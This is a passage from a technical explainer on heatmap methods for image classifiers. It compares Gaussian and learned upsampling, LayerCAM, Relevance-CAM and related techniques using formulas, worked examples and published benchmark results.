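How much the blank band matters depends on how strongly its pixels influence the cells above. The 196 pixels are the theoretical receptive field, but most of the influence comes from the smaller effective receptive field in its middle. Luo and colleagues measured this influence with a gradient, which is how much the cell's value changes when a pixel changes slightly.

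They started with the simplest case, a stack of $n$ convolutional layers whose filters are $k$ cells wide with equal weights. On its way from a pixel to the cell, a path can shift a little to either side at every layer. The total shift is a sum of $n$ small independent steps, and such sums approach a bell curve as $n$ grows. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

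Five layers of 3 by 3 filters have a theoretical receptive field 11 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 1.8 pixels. With twenty layers, the theoretical width almost quadruples to 41 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles to 3.7. The share of the receptive field that has much influence therefore shrinks as the stack gets deeper.

Real networks have uneven weights, ReLUs and strides, so the formula doesn't hold exactly, but the pattern does. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Its top cells had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after.

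For VGG-16, Kim and colleagues averaged the gradients over many images and fitted a bell curve to the result. The curve fitted closely and had standard deviations of 31.8 pixels in one direction and 33.4 in the other. Two standard deviations on either side of the centre make a patch about 130 pixels wide. This is smaller than the theoretical 196 pixels but still about eight times as wide as the 16-pixel square that the cell occupies on the heatmap.

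If influence spreads the same way in the masked network, the fifth row of cells responds to pixels in row 105 at about 60% of its peak sensitivity, row 138 at about 14%, and row 169 at about 1%. The fifth row therefore depends considerably on the upper half of the blank band and hardly at all on its lower end.

Some networks have receptive fields with gaps in them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of DeepLab, an image segmentation network whose filters skip pixels. Its receptive fields resemble a checkerboard, and so do its class activation maps, even when the object is in only one place.

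### Gaussian upsampling

Kim and colleagues argue that enlargement should use the measured receptive field instead of the tent. In their Gaussian upsampling, every cell spreads its value over the image in the shape of its bell curve, and the pixel's value is the sum of what it gets from all cells:

$$L^c_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij} \exp\left[-\frac{(x - x_i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} - \frac{(y - y_j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

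Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the cell's coordinates on the image, and $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the measured standard deviations. In the masked network, this would put some heat in the band that HiResCAM leaves blank.

Gaussian upsampling produces a less sharp heatmap than bilinear interpolation. On the 14 by 14 grid of VGG-16, a single active cell is 16 pixels wide at half height with bilinear interpolation and 75 to 79 pixels wide with Gaussian upsampling. At the 15% threshold, the width grows from 27 pixels to between 124 and 130, more than half the width of the image. Bilinear interpolation shows two equally hot cells as separate peaks if there is one cold cell between them. With Gaussian upsampling, they merge into one peak if they are less than about 64 pixels, or four cells, apart. Kim and colleagues accept this loss of sharpness because they aim to link cells to pixels correctly,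 not to raise the resolution.

They used each map to mask photos from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, and measured how far the network's confidence in the class fell. The average drop was 46.6% with Grad-CAM and 21.9% with their method. But a wider map hides less of the photo, which by itself keeps the confidence up. When they kept the hottest half of the pixels for every method, the drops were 47.9% and 39.9%, so most of the original advantage came from the width of the maps.

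The remaining advantage isn't clearly due to Gaussian upsampling either, because their full method also replaces Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with position-wise ones. They report that Gaussian upsampling gave worse results with ordinary Grad-CAM, and they attribute this to smoothing the map twice.

On average, Gaussian upsampling still better describes what a cell depends on, but it can be wrong for a particular photo because the curve is an average over many images. A cell may get nearly all its evidence from one ear at the side of its receptive field, but the formula would put the most heat in the middle.

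### Thin objects and smooth blobs

Interpolation can't recover detail that the grid has lost. A 7 by 7 map has no fine details left even before it is enlarged, although Domeniconi and colleagues write that enlarging a map obscures them. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) write more generally in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* that even ideal upsampling cannot restore the original high-resolution information. They studied networks that produce a value for every pixel. In these networks, bilinear upsampling often over-smooths edges and misses thin details, and trained upsampling filters are a common alternative.

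The best-known example in heatmaps comes from Selvaraju and colleagues, whose maps missed thin bicycles, possibly because of the 14 by 14 grid. They were using the maps as starting points for training a second network to outline objects. In another failure from the same experiment, the outlines covered two people's faces but not their clothes. The researchers suspect the network found faces more distinctive. One picture of bicycles can't rule out a similar explanation, such as the network relying on the riders or the road.

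A coarse map can still mark a small object, because a filter can respond strongly to something that fills only part of a cell. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning system with the same 14 by 14 grid, the map marked every kite in a photo of people flying kites, although the kites were small. But the map can't show the shape of such a small object. A bicycle tube 4 pixels wide either doesn't appear or becomes a band at least 16 pixels wide at half its peak value. Two parallel tubes can appear as separate bands only if a cell with a lower value lies between them, so they must be about 32 pixels apart on this grid and 64 on a 7 by 7 grid.

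Large objects have the opposite problem, because a smooth blob over them looks more exact than it is. *CAMERAS* (2021), which combines maps from several image sizes, defends bilinear interpolation as a simple function of the model's own signals that should add no outside assumptions to the map. This holds at the cell centres, but between them the slope of the heat comes from the tent function used for interpolation, which is the same for every model and image. The paper also includes a lemma that interpolation becomes less accurate as the gap between the map and image sizes grows, and the gap from 7 to 224 is large.

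*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of heatmap methods, found square blocks in the maps of three vision transformers that end in a 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both showed the blocks, which suggests that the grid causes them. The blocks' edges line up with the cell boundaries, which is odd for maps enlarged with bilinear interpolation, because that method puts creases through the cells' centres. The benchmark also warns against reading too much into Grad-CAM's high scores on the Pointing Game, which only checks whether the hottest point falls on the object. If a large object is in the middle of the photo, a coarse blob can easily pass without following the object's outline.

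A comparison by Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, makes it possible to measure what smoothing alone does to a heatmap's scores. Their paper is mainly about a way to combine layers, but they also enlarged ordinary last-layer Grad-CAM maps with both formulas for six networks, using photos from PASCAL VOC 2012. They computed the IoU against the object's true outline instead of a box. For the insertion score, they started from a blurred photo, restored the hottest pixels first, and tracked the network's confidence. Higher is better for both, and these are the averages for correctly classified photos:

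| Network | IoU, bilinear | IoU, nearest | Insertion, bilinear | Insertion, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.760 | 0.789 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| VGG-16 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.387 | 0.799 | 0.810 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.299 | 0.658 | 0.651 |

Bilinear maps match the outlines slightly better for all six networks, probably because objects are rounder than the square blocks in the other maps. The blocky maps get better insertion scores for four of the six. Both maps of a photo are enlarged from the same network values, so these differences don't reflect anything about the model. If a new method beats Grad-CAM by 0.01 in IoU, that gain is no larger than what changing the interpolation formula can produce.

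Wall and colleagues think that nearest-neighbour maps are arguably more faithful to the network, because its filters work on a grid, and that bilinear maps are easier to read. The blocks in a nearest-neighbour map show the viewer how few values the coarse map contains, but their hard edges wrongly suggest that each cell depends only on the pixels inside its square.

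## Sharper maps from learned upsampling

Unlike fixed interpolation, a trained upsampler can use the photo, so it can stop the heat at a dog's outline instead of fading it out over the width of a cell. The resulting maps often fit objects much better. But the outline is in the photo whether or not the classifier used it, so a good fit doesn't show that the added detail comes from the model.

### F-CAM: a decoder trained on the coarse map

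*F-CAM* (Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues, 2021) is designed to locate objects without training on boxes or outlines drawn by people. It adds a second network, called a decoder, to a trained classifier. The decoder takes channels from early and late layers of the classifier and enlarges them step by step to the size of the image. For each pixel, it outputs a probability of foreground and a probability of background, which add up to 1. The map of foreground probabilities replaces the heatmap.

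The training labels come from the coarse map. Belharbi and colleagues enlarge the map for the correct class by interpolation and treat all pixels above an automatic threshold as foreground. They treat the pixels with the lowest activations, between 10% and 70% of the image depending on the dataset, as background. Many of these labels are wrong because the coarse map is a blob, so each training step uses only one random pixel from each region.

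The classifier stays frozen while the decoder learns from a loss with three terms:

- The pixel term penalises the decoder when it gets the sampled pixels wrong.
- The colour term penalises it for putting similar neighbouring pixels in different regions.
- The size term pushes both regions to be large, so that the foreground doesn't shrink to the most distinctive part of the object, such as a bird's head.

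Write $S^t_i$ for the probability that pixel $i$ belongs to region $t$ (foreground or background), and $W_{ij}$ for a weight that is large when pixels $i$ and $j$ are close together and similar in colour. The colour term is then

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_t \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} \, S^t_i \, (1 - S^t_j)$$

It is small when the boundary between the regions runs along a change of colour, so minimising the loss directly trains the decoder to follow edges in the photo.

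The gains in localization were large. On a collection of bird photos, Belharbi and colleagues counted how often the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. On OpenImages, a collection with more varied objects, they scored individual pixels against the object's true outline. These are the averages over VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, starting from CAM:

| Map | Birds located (%) | OpenImages pixel score (%) |
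|---|---|---|
| Coarse CAM, interpolated | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Decoder, pixel term only | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Pixel and size terms | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| Pixel and colour terms | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| All three terms | 86.5 | 70.6 |

A fixed blob in the middle of every photo locates 59.7% of the birds, so the coarse map had hardly beaten that.

The pixel term alone accounts for about 70% of the gain on birds and half of the gain on OpenImages. This part of the gain may still depend on edges in the photo. Removing the colour term removes the explicit reward for following edges, but the decoder can still use them because it takes in the classifier's early channels, which contain them. Belharbi and colleagues chose this type of network partly because it captures low-level image statistics well.

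F-CAM has other weaknesses as an explanation of the classifier. The decoder has a single foreground map for all classes, so it can't produce separate maps for a cat and a dog in the same photo. That map has no effect on the class score. And because the decoder learns from the whole training set, it could outline the bird in a photo where the classifier had relied on the water. In the reported failures, by contrast, the coarse map largely misses the object, so the decoder learns from wrong labels and misses it too.

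Belharbi and colleagues say their sharper maps are easier to interpret, but their experiments measure how well the maps match annotated objects, not whether the highlighted pixels affect the class score. They also used annotated validation photos to choose the training settings, so the gains depend on some human labelling of object positions.

### FeatUp and JAFAR: enlarging the features

Another approach enlarges the feature maps without changing the heatmap formula. *FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton et al., 2024) and *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon et al., 2025) both tested this on vision transformers that turn a 224 by 224 pixel photo into a 14 by 14 grid. The upsampler uses the photo as a guide to enlarge every channel to 224 by 224. CAM (in the FeatUp test) or Grad-CAM (in the JAFAR test) then combines the enlarged channels into a heatmap with its usual channel weights.

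JAFAR and the faster version of FeatUp compute each pixel's features as a weighted average of the coarse cells. With $A^k_t$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $t$, the value at pixel $x$ is

$$\hat{A}^k(x) = \sum_t \alpha(x,t) \, A^k_t, \qquad \alpha(x,t) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha(x,t) = 1$$

Bilinear interpolation has the same form, with weights $\alpha$ that depend only on the distance between pixel and cell. Fast FeatUp also gives more weight to places where the photo resembles the pixel, as measured by a small trained network. It doubles the grid several times. JAFAR computes a description of the pixel from the photo, and a description of each cell from both the photo and the model's coarse features. It gives more weight to cells whose descriptions better match the pixel's.

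The two upsamplers learn these weights differently. For FeatUp, Fu and colleagues shift, crop, zoom or flip a photo slightly and run the model on each version. They train the upsampler so that the photo's enlarged features, once changed in the same way and reduced to the coarse grid by a trained blur, match the model's features for that version. For JAFAR, Couairon and colleagues run the model on a photo at full size and again at a half to a quarter of that size, then train the upsampler to turn the small version's features into those of the large one.

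FeatUp also has a slower version, which fits a new small network to each photo. This network takes a pixel's position and colour and outputs its features directly, so it isn't limited to averaging cells.

FeatUp and JAFAR both tested the heatmaps by masking 2,000 ImageNet photos. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the model's confidence in the class falls when it is given only the hot part of the photo, and Average Increase is the percentage of photos for which the confidence rises. The FeatUp test keeps the hottest half of the pixels and blurs the rest, while the JAFAR test keeps every pixel with positive heat and removes the rest. The table includes SAPA, an upsampler from image segmentation, and two ways of getting a finer grid from the model itself: enlarging the input photo and cutting it into overlapping patches.

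| Upsampling | Drop, FeatUp test | Increase, FeatUp test | Drop, JAFAR test | Increase, JAFAR test | Area of map, JAFAR test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 59.9 |
| FeatUp, fast | 9.83 | 5.24 | 15.3 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| FeatUp, fitted to each photo | 8.84 | 5.60 | – | – | – |
| JAFAR | – | – | 17.4 | 30.9 | 44.1 |
| SAPA | 10.62 | 4.85 | 8.5 | 32.7 | 69.6 |
| Enlarged photo | 13.66 | 3.95 | 48.8 | 12.8 | 38.0 |
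| Overlapping patches | 11.48 | 4.97 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 54.2 |

All values are percentages. A lower drop and a higher increase are better.

FeatUp improves only slightly on bilinear interpolation in its own test. The Average Increase corresponds to about 98 of 2,000 photos for bilinear interpolation, 105 for FeatUp's fast version and 112 for its slower one. The fast version's Average Drop is 0.41 points lower than that of bilinear interpolation. This is about the same as bilinear interpolation's improvement over the coarse features without upsampling, which have an Average Drop of 10.69.

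In the JAFAR test, the area covered varies between maps and affects the results. SAPA has the best Average Drop and Average Increase, but its maps cover the most area and so hide the least of the photo. In the FeatUp test, where every map keeps half the pixels, SAPA does slightly worse than bilinear interpolation. The two tests use different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

Couairon and colleagues therefore emphasise a combined score that also rewards small maps and maps that stay the same when recomputed on the masked photo. JAFAR scores 73.3 and bilinear interpolation 61.7. If JAFAR's maps had the same area as the bilinear ones and the other two parts of its score were unchanged, it would score 62.5, so nearly all of its lead comes from its smaller maps. The smaller maps are still an advantage, because they keep less of each photo, yet confidence drops slightly less.

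### Where the sharp edges come from

The weighted-average formula shows what the photo contributes. Fromme, Markowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Pixels*, point out that with such weights, it makes no difference whether one enlarges the features before or after applying a linear classifier. The same holds for a class activation map. If $M^c_t$ is the coarse map's value for class $c$ in cell $t$, then

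$$\sum_k w^c_k \hat{A}^k(x) = \sum_t \alpha(x,t) \sum_k w^c_k A^k_t = \sum_t \alpha(x,t) \, M^c_t$$

For Grad-CAM, the equation applies before the final ReLU. Computing the heatmap from enlarged features therefore gives the same result as enlarging the coarse heatmap with the same weights. The upsampler spreads the existing heat over the pixels without adding evidence about the class.

Suppose a cell on a brown dog has the value 8 and the next cell, on grass, has 0. Two adjacent pixels lie halfway between the centres, one on the dog and one on the grass. Bilinear interpolation gives both about 4. If the guide instead puts 95% of each pixel's weight on the cell with the matching colour, the dog pixel gets 7.6 and the grass pixel 0.4, so the heat stops at the dog's outline. If the 8 had come entirely from the dog's collar, these weights would still spread the heat over the fur and stop it at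 the same outline.

In their own experiment, Fromme and colleagues measured how much precision the photo can supply. They photographed a colour chart of 24 patches separated by a dark frame and used a frozen vision transformer whose cells were 50 pixels wide. They assigned each pixel to a patch or to the frame and computed the IoU in a narrow band along the true edges. Features enlarged by bilinear interpolation scored 13%, and features enlarged with the image as a guide scored 67%. The raw colour measurements, without the transformer, scored 63%, so the image-guided edges were about as accurate as edges obtained from the image alone.

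A colour chart suits this method because every change of colour is a true boundary. On images of placenta and mouth tissue, the same settings also copied texture, reflections and noise from the image into the features. *PixelUp* (2026) finds more generally that untrained image-guided filters follow texture and colour rather than content. In a medical heatmap, a reflection on wet tissue could therefore look like the edge of a finding.

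Trained upsamplers still depend on the photo. *NAF* (Chambon, Couairon and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to JAFAR that computes its upsampling weights from the photo alone. For a given photo and grid, the weights are the same whichever vision model produced the features, so the edges can't reflect any difference in what the models used. On a standard segmentation test with four models, NAF improved on nearest-neighbour interpolation by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 5.1 for JAFAR, so placing edges well doesn't require the model's own features.

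*AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida et al., 2026) states that the missing detail "has to come from the image". Its upsampler starts from ordinary interpolation and learns only a correction, which the paper found was concentrated on outlines and fine details such as whiskers and fur. The paper tested the method on segmentation and on following objects through videos, not on heatmaps. In its segmentation comparison, fast FeatUp did slightly worse than bilinear interpolation on average across seven models, so image guidance doesn't guarantee an improvement even for the tasks it suits best.

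### Do the authors' replies answer the objection?

*Upsample Anything* (2025) describes its method as strictly reweighting existing features, and Couairon and colleagues apply JAFAR's weights directly to the model's features to preserve their content. No pixel in the enlarged heatmap can therefore be hotter than the hottest coarse cell. But the photo has a large influence on where the heat ends, which is what the objection is about.

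*AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger constraint by requiring the enlarged features, during training, to match the original ones when reduced to the coarse grid again. This discourages the upsampler from moving heat between cells, but it doesn't constrain how heat is arranged within a cell. Wimmer and colleagues also found that JAFAR sometimes draws on distant, unrelated parts of the image, so *AnyUp* lets each pixel draw only on nearby cells. A pixel in a JAFAR heatmap could therefore get its heat from a distant, unrelated part of the image.

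JAFAR's training addresses this concern better, because its targets are the model's own features at a finer resolution. The upsampler learns which edges in a photo tend to coincide with changes in those features. However, the targets have at most 32 by 32 cells, while the heatmap has 224 by 224 pixels, so JAFAR extrapolates any finer edges from the photo. The targets also come from a larger version of the photo, and the model may compute different features for that version than for the one it classified.

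The masking tests don't settle the question either. A mask that follows the dog's outline keeps the whole dog, so the model can usually still recognise it, whichever part it relied on in the original photo. A mask made from the object's outline alone would be a useful control, but neither comparison includes one. Enlarging the input photo and using overlapping patches both add detail computed by the model, and both have a worse Average Drop than bilinear interpolation in the two tests. But they give the model inputs or patches unlike those in its training, which could explain the poor scores.

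The slower version of FeatUp is the most likely to add detail that comes from the model. Shifting a photo by a few pixels changes what falls into each cell, so the model's responses to shifted copies contain information about positions within the cell. The slower version fits its features to these responses for the photo being explained, whereas the fast version uses shifted photos only in training. The slower version also has the lowest Average Drop in the FeatUp test.

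But this version also takes every pixel's colour as an input. Fu and colleagues report that adding colour dramatically improves resolution and fine detail, and they show this with example pictures. They don't give Average Drop or Average Increase without colour, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the shifted views and how much from the photo's colours.

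## LayerCAM and other ways to make earlier layers usable

An earlier layer has a finer grid that the network computed itself, so its detail doesn't have to come from a separate upsampler. But Grad-CAM's weights work badly there. *LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) gives every cell of every channel its own weight, aiming to make maps from early layers reliable enough to locate objects precisely, using networks trained only on image labels.

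### LayerCAM's rule

LayerCAM takes the gradient at each cell, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by the activation at the same cell. It then adds up the channels and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right)$$

In the example of the striped cat and the striped cushion, both activations are 4 and the gradients are 3 and −1. Grad-CAM marked the two equally, but LayerCAM gives

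$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

LayerCAM separates the cat from the cushion because it applies each gradient at its own location. Dropping the negative gradient would not have been enough. If Grad-CAM averaged only the positive gradients, the channel's weight would be 3/4 = 0.75 and both places would get 3, making the cushion hotter than before. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) notes that some software does this and still labels the result Grad-CAM.

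This matters most at early layers. The documentation page MMPretrain's *cam visualization* accordingly describes LayerCAM as working better "especially in lower layers".

### Rescaling the early maps

Jiang and colleagues combine the maps from several layers into one. An early map may have a few strong points and much weaker values elsewhere, which would hardly be visible next to a late map. A rescaling step raises the weak values:

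$$\hat{M} = \tanh(\gamma M)$$

Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off towards 1. Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient* shows that the TorchCAM package uses $\gamma = 2$ and cites the LayerCAM paper for the formula. The package's scaling function applies the formula to every map it receives, whether from an early or a late layer.

In a map whose values already run from 0 to 1, a cell with 0.2 becomes tanh(0.4) = 0.38 and the peak becomes tanh(2) = 0.96, so the cell rises from 20% of the peak to 39%. Without a fixed range, tanh could erase the differences between values. For example, 3 and 12 would both become almost exactly 1.

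The cells keep the same ranking by value, so the hottest point doesn't move, but a region drawn at a fixed threshold grows. At a threshold of 15% of the maximum, a cell is now included if it had only about 7% of the original peak value. The larger region may fit the object better, but it contains no new evidence about the class.

### How well single-layer maps locate objects

Jiang and colleagues applied LayerCAM to drawing boxes around objects, outlining objects, and finding surface defects. Other groups have since tested it on all three tasks, with mixed results.

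Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, trained VGG-16 with only image-level labels and turned its maps into outlines with an automatic threshold. They scored the outlines by mean IoU, which is IoU averaged over classes. On PASCAL VOC 2012, LayerCAM at the last stage scored 26.1%, against 25.3% for Grad-CAM. On KSDD2, a set of photos of industrial surfaces, it scored 20.5%, against 25.7% for Grad-CAM. LayerCAM found 79% of the defective pixels there, but 78% of the pixels it marked were not defective. LayerCAM's per-cell weights are therefore no clear improvement at the last stage, where Grad-CAM already works fairly well.

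*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) evaluates bounding boxes on ImageNet by the share of photos for which the network's top guess was correct and the box was accurate enough. Its method scored 51.7%, 4.5 points higher than LayerCAM, so LayerCAM scored about 47.2%.

### What LayerCAM hides

HiResCAM also uses each cell's own gradient, but it includes negative products when it sums over the channels. If one channel contributes +2 at a cell and another contributes −3, LayerCAM drops the −3 and shows 2, while HiResCAM gets a sum of −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0.

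LayerCAM hides evidence against the class wherever the same cell also contains evidence for it. Suppose the class is "wolf", the photo shows a husky, and one cell covers the whole head. The pointed ears raise the "wolf" score, and a collar lowers it by more. LayerCAM marks the head, while HiResCAM leaves it blank. LayerCAM is better for finding the animal, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the network rejected "wolf", because the map shows the ears' contribution but not the collar's.

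LayerCAM and HiResCAM differ even at the last layer of a ResNet, where HiResCAM matches CAM apart from the ReLU and a constant factor. LayerCAM leaves out every channel with a negative weight for the class, so its cells do not add up to the class score.

Cai makes the difference precise with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the cells of the grid. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when the cell joins a group of other cells, taken over all possible groups. If one approximates the network by a straight line around the current activations, a cell adds the same amount to every group:

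$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

This is HiResCAM before its final ReLU. The approximation can be poor at early layers, where many ReLUs lie between the cell and the score. LayerCAM lacks even this approximate justification, and Cai criticises it for conflating locating objects with explaining a decision.

One of Cai's test cases uses a photo of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, with the heatmap computed for the least likely class, a flower called "yellow lady's slipper". A good explanation should not highlight the animals. LayerCAM is poorly suited to this case because any channel that responds to the animals and has a positive gradient for the flower adds heat, and no other channel can subtract it. Rescaling the map for display then turns its hottest part bright red, however weak the evidence was.

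Cai also describes Grad-CAM Elementwise, which applies the inner ReLU to the product instead of the gradient. The two rules give the same map when all activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. They can differ in networks such as EfficientNet, whose activation function can output small negative values.

### Holes from max pooling

In networks with max pooling, LayerCAM's maps from early layers tend to break up into separate dots. When Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) used VGG-16 to outline laser damage on large optical components in *Continuous gradient fusion class activation mapping*, LayerCAM sometimes split one damaged spot into several.

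They traced the dots to the zero gradients of the values that max pooling discards. Suppose the four values in a window are 1, 2, 0 and 4, and the gradient after pooling is 3:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(G) \odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

After pooling, LayerCAM would give the single remaining cell 4 × 3 = 12, the same total. The totals match for every channel and every window, so the 14 by 14 LayerCAM map at conv5_3 is the 7 by 7 map from after the pooling, with each cell's heat divided among four smaller cells. Han and colleagues describe such maps as coarse maps enlarged by filling in zeros, and conclude that they contain little extra detail.

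The location of each largest value gives information about position, but it can only move heat within a coarse cell.

Han and colleagues fill the holes by giving all four cells an equal share of the gradient. In the example, each cell gets 0.75, so the map's top row becomes 0.75 and 1.5 and its bottom row 0 and 3. The map is smoother, but two of its cells now have heat from discarded activations, as in Grad-CAM.

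They also found that early maps marked small damage well but large damage only at its edges. A cell with a small receptive field in the middle of a large, even patch has no edge or corner to respond to. They therefore add the brightness of the original photo to the map, then keep only the area that the last layer marks. Damage appears bright on a dark background in these photos, so this can fill in the large spots. But the heat added inside them comes directly from the image and doesn't show that the classifier used those pixels.

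To fill the gaps, Region-CAM instead sums each layer's positive gradients, without multiplying them by the activations, and then sums across layers. It uses a clustering algorithm to group cells with similar features and averages the heat within each group. On the PASCAL VOC training images, its mean IoU was 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for CAM.

The clusters come from the classifier's own early features, unlike the edges drawn by a separate upsampler. But Cai and Abhayaratne note that the cluster boundaries are the same for every class. Averaging within a cluster also relies on their assumption that all its points have the same meaning, so heat from a dog's collar could again spread over the fur. Their stated goal is to cover complete objects, which they distinguish from showing what contributed to a prediction.

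### Shattered gradients and Relevance-CAM

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor quality of maps from early layers to shattered gradients, meaning that the gradients at intermediate layers of deep networks become noisy and jump from one cell to the next. A ReLU passes the gradient on unchanged if its input is 0.01 and blocks it if its input is −0.01. When many layers separate a cell from the class score, tiny differences between neighbouring cells can cause their gradients to pass through different ReLUs, so the gradients may have little in common.

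Lee and colleagues also object that a gradient measures sensitivity, when an explanation should measure contribution. Suppose the score is a linear function of two activations. The first is 10 and has a gradient of 0.1, so it contributes 1. The second is 0.1 and has a gradient of 2, so it contributes 0.2. Gradient-based weights rank the second higher, although it contributes less.

Relevance-CAM therefore bases its channel weights on relevance, the share of the class score that each cell receives on the way back through the network. With $x_i$ for an activation, $w^+_{ij}$ for the positive part of the weight from cell $i$ to cell $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ for the relevance of cell $j$, the rule is

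$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Suppose cell $j$ has a relevance of 6 and three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 5 and weights 1, 4 and −3. The products are 2, 4 and −15, and the negative one counts as 0, so the inputs receive 2, 4 and 0. The shares always add up to the cell's relevance. A small change in an activation usually changes the shares only a little, but it can switch a gradient on or off.

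By itself, this rule tends to produce similar maps for different classes. Relevance-CAM corrects this at the output by starting the chosen class with its score $z$ and each of the other $N - 1$ classes with $-z/(N-1)$. A channel that supports all classes about equally then gets a weight near zero.

In Lee and colleagues' tench photo, Grad-CAM's weights at conv4_x of ResNet-50 were noisy and spread over many channels, while the relevance weights were concentrated in a few. They also compared Relevance-CAM with Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM. Score-CAM masks the photo with each enlarged channel and sets the channel's weight by the resulting class score, without using gradients. The table adds these two methods to the test that keeps the hottest half of the pixels. It shows the average drop in class probability in percent, where lower is better.

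| Method | ResNet-50, conv3_x | ResNet-50, conv5_x | VGG-16, third pooling | VGG-16, last pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 75 | 23 | 85 | 23 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71 | 22 | 87 | 23 |
| Score-CAM | 57 | 22 | 76 | 21 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39 | 22 | 72 | 22 |

The choice of method hardly matters at the end of both networks, but the two gradient-free methods do better at the earlier layers, which supports the diagnosis. At the first stage of ResNet-50, Score-CAM had an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.13 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

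Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once per channel, or 512 times at conv3_x, while Relevance-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) describes Score-CAM as unusable at shallow layers and LayerCAM as one of the few methods that work there. Lee and colleagues did not include LayerCAM in their comparison, so their results don't show whether per-cell weights or better channel weights help more.

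Lee and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. In their example, the Relevance-CAM map at conv3_x lost its detail, so at least in that image, the detail depends on what the network has learned.

### What noise does to LayerCAM

LayerCAM still uses gradients, so shattering affects it too. An extreme case shows how. Suppose the gradients at an early layer are pure noise that follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and have nothing to do with the activations. Half of them are negative and LayerCAM drops these, but the rest don't cancel. The average weight is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, and the expected map is

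$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^c_{ij}\right] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_k A^k_{ij}$$

This is the sum of all channels. In an early layer it mostly shows the photo's edges and textures, and it is the same for every class if the noise is equally strong. At a cell where 256 channels all have the value 1, LayerCAM would show about $102\sigma$, give or take $9\sigma$. HiResCAM's sum would average zero, with a typical size of $16\sigma$, because its positive and negative terms largely cancel.

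LayerCAM would produce a sharp map full of contours even if the gradients contained no information, so it is risky to judge maps from early layers by eye. Real gradients contain information as well as noise, so a real LayerCAM map lies somewhere between that map and a useful one.

Dong and colleagues tried to reduce the noise with gradient truncation, which sets all negative gradients to zero, along with the smallest positive ones in each channel up to a chosen percentile $\delta$. They assume that larger gradients are more important and less noisy. However, even a channel whose gradients are all noise keeps about 80% of its positive gradients when $\delta = 20$.

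They started from ordinary Grad-CAM in VGG-16. On PASCAL VOC, its mean IoU was 25.3% at the last stage and 14.0%, 11.7%, 10.9% and 10.1% at successively earlier ones. Adding up all five maps gave 21.6%, so the early maps did more harm than good. Truncation changed that:

| Maps added up over five stages | PASCAL VOC, mean IoU (%) | KSDD2, mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 | – |
| Grad-CAM, negative gradients removed | 26.9 | 33.0 |
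| Grad-CAM, truncated at δ = 20 | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| LayerCAM | 30.8 | 28.9 |

Removing the negative gradients improved the combined map by 5.3 points but the last stage's map by only 0.9. This fits the explanation that positive and negative gradients cancel when Grad-CAM averages them, and cancel more at early layers. LayerCAM did better on everyday photos, while truncated Grad-CAM did better on surface defects, so neither kind of weight is better in general.

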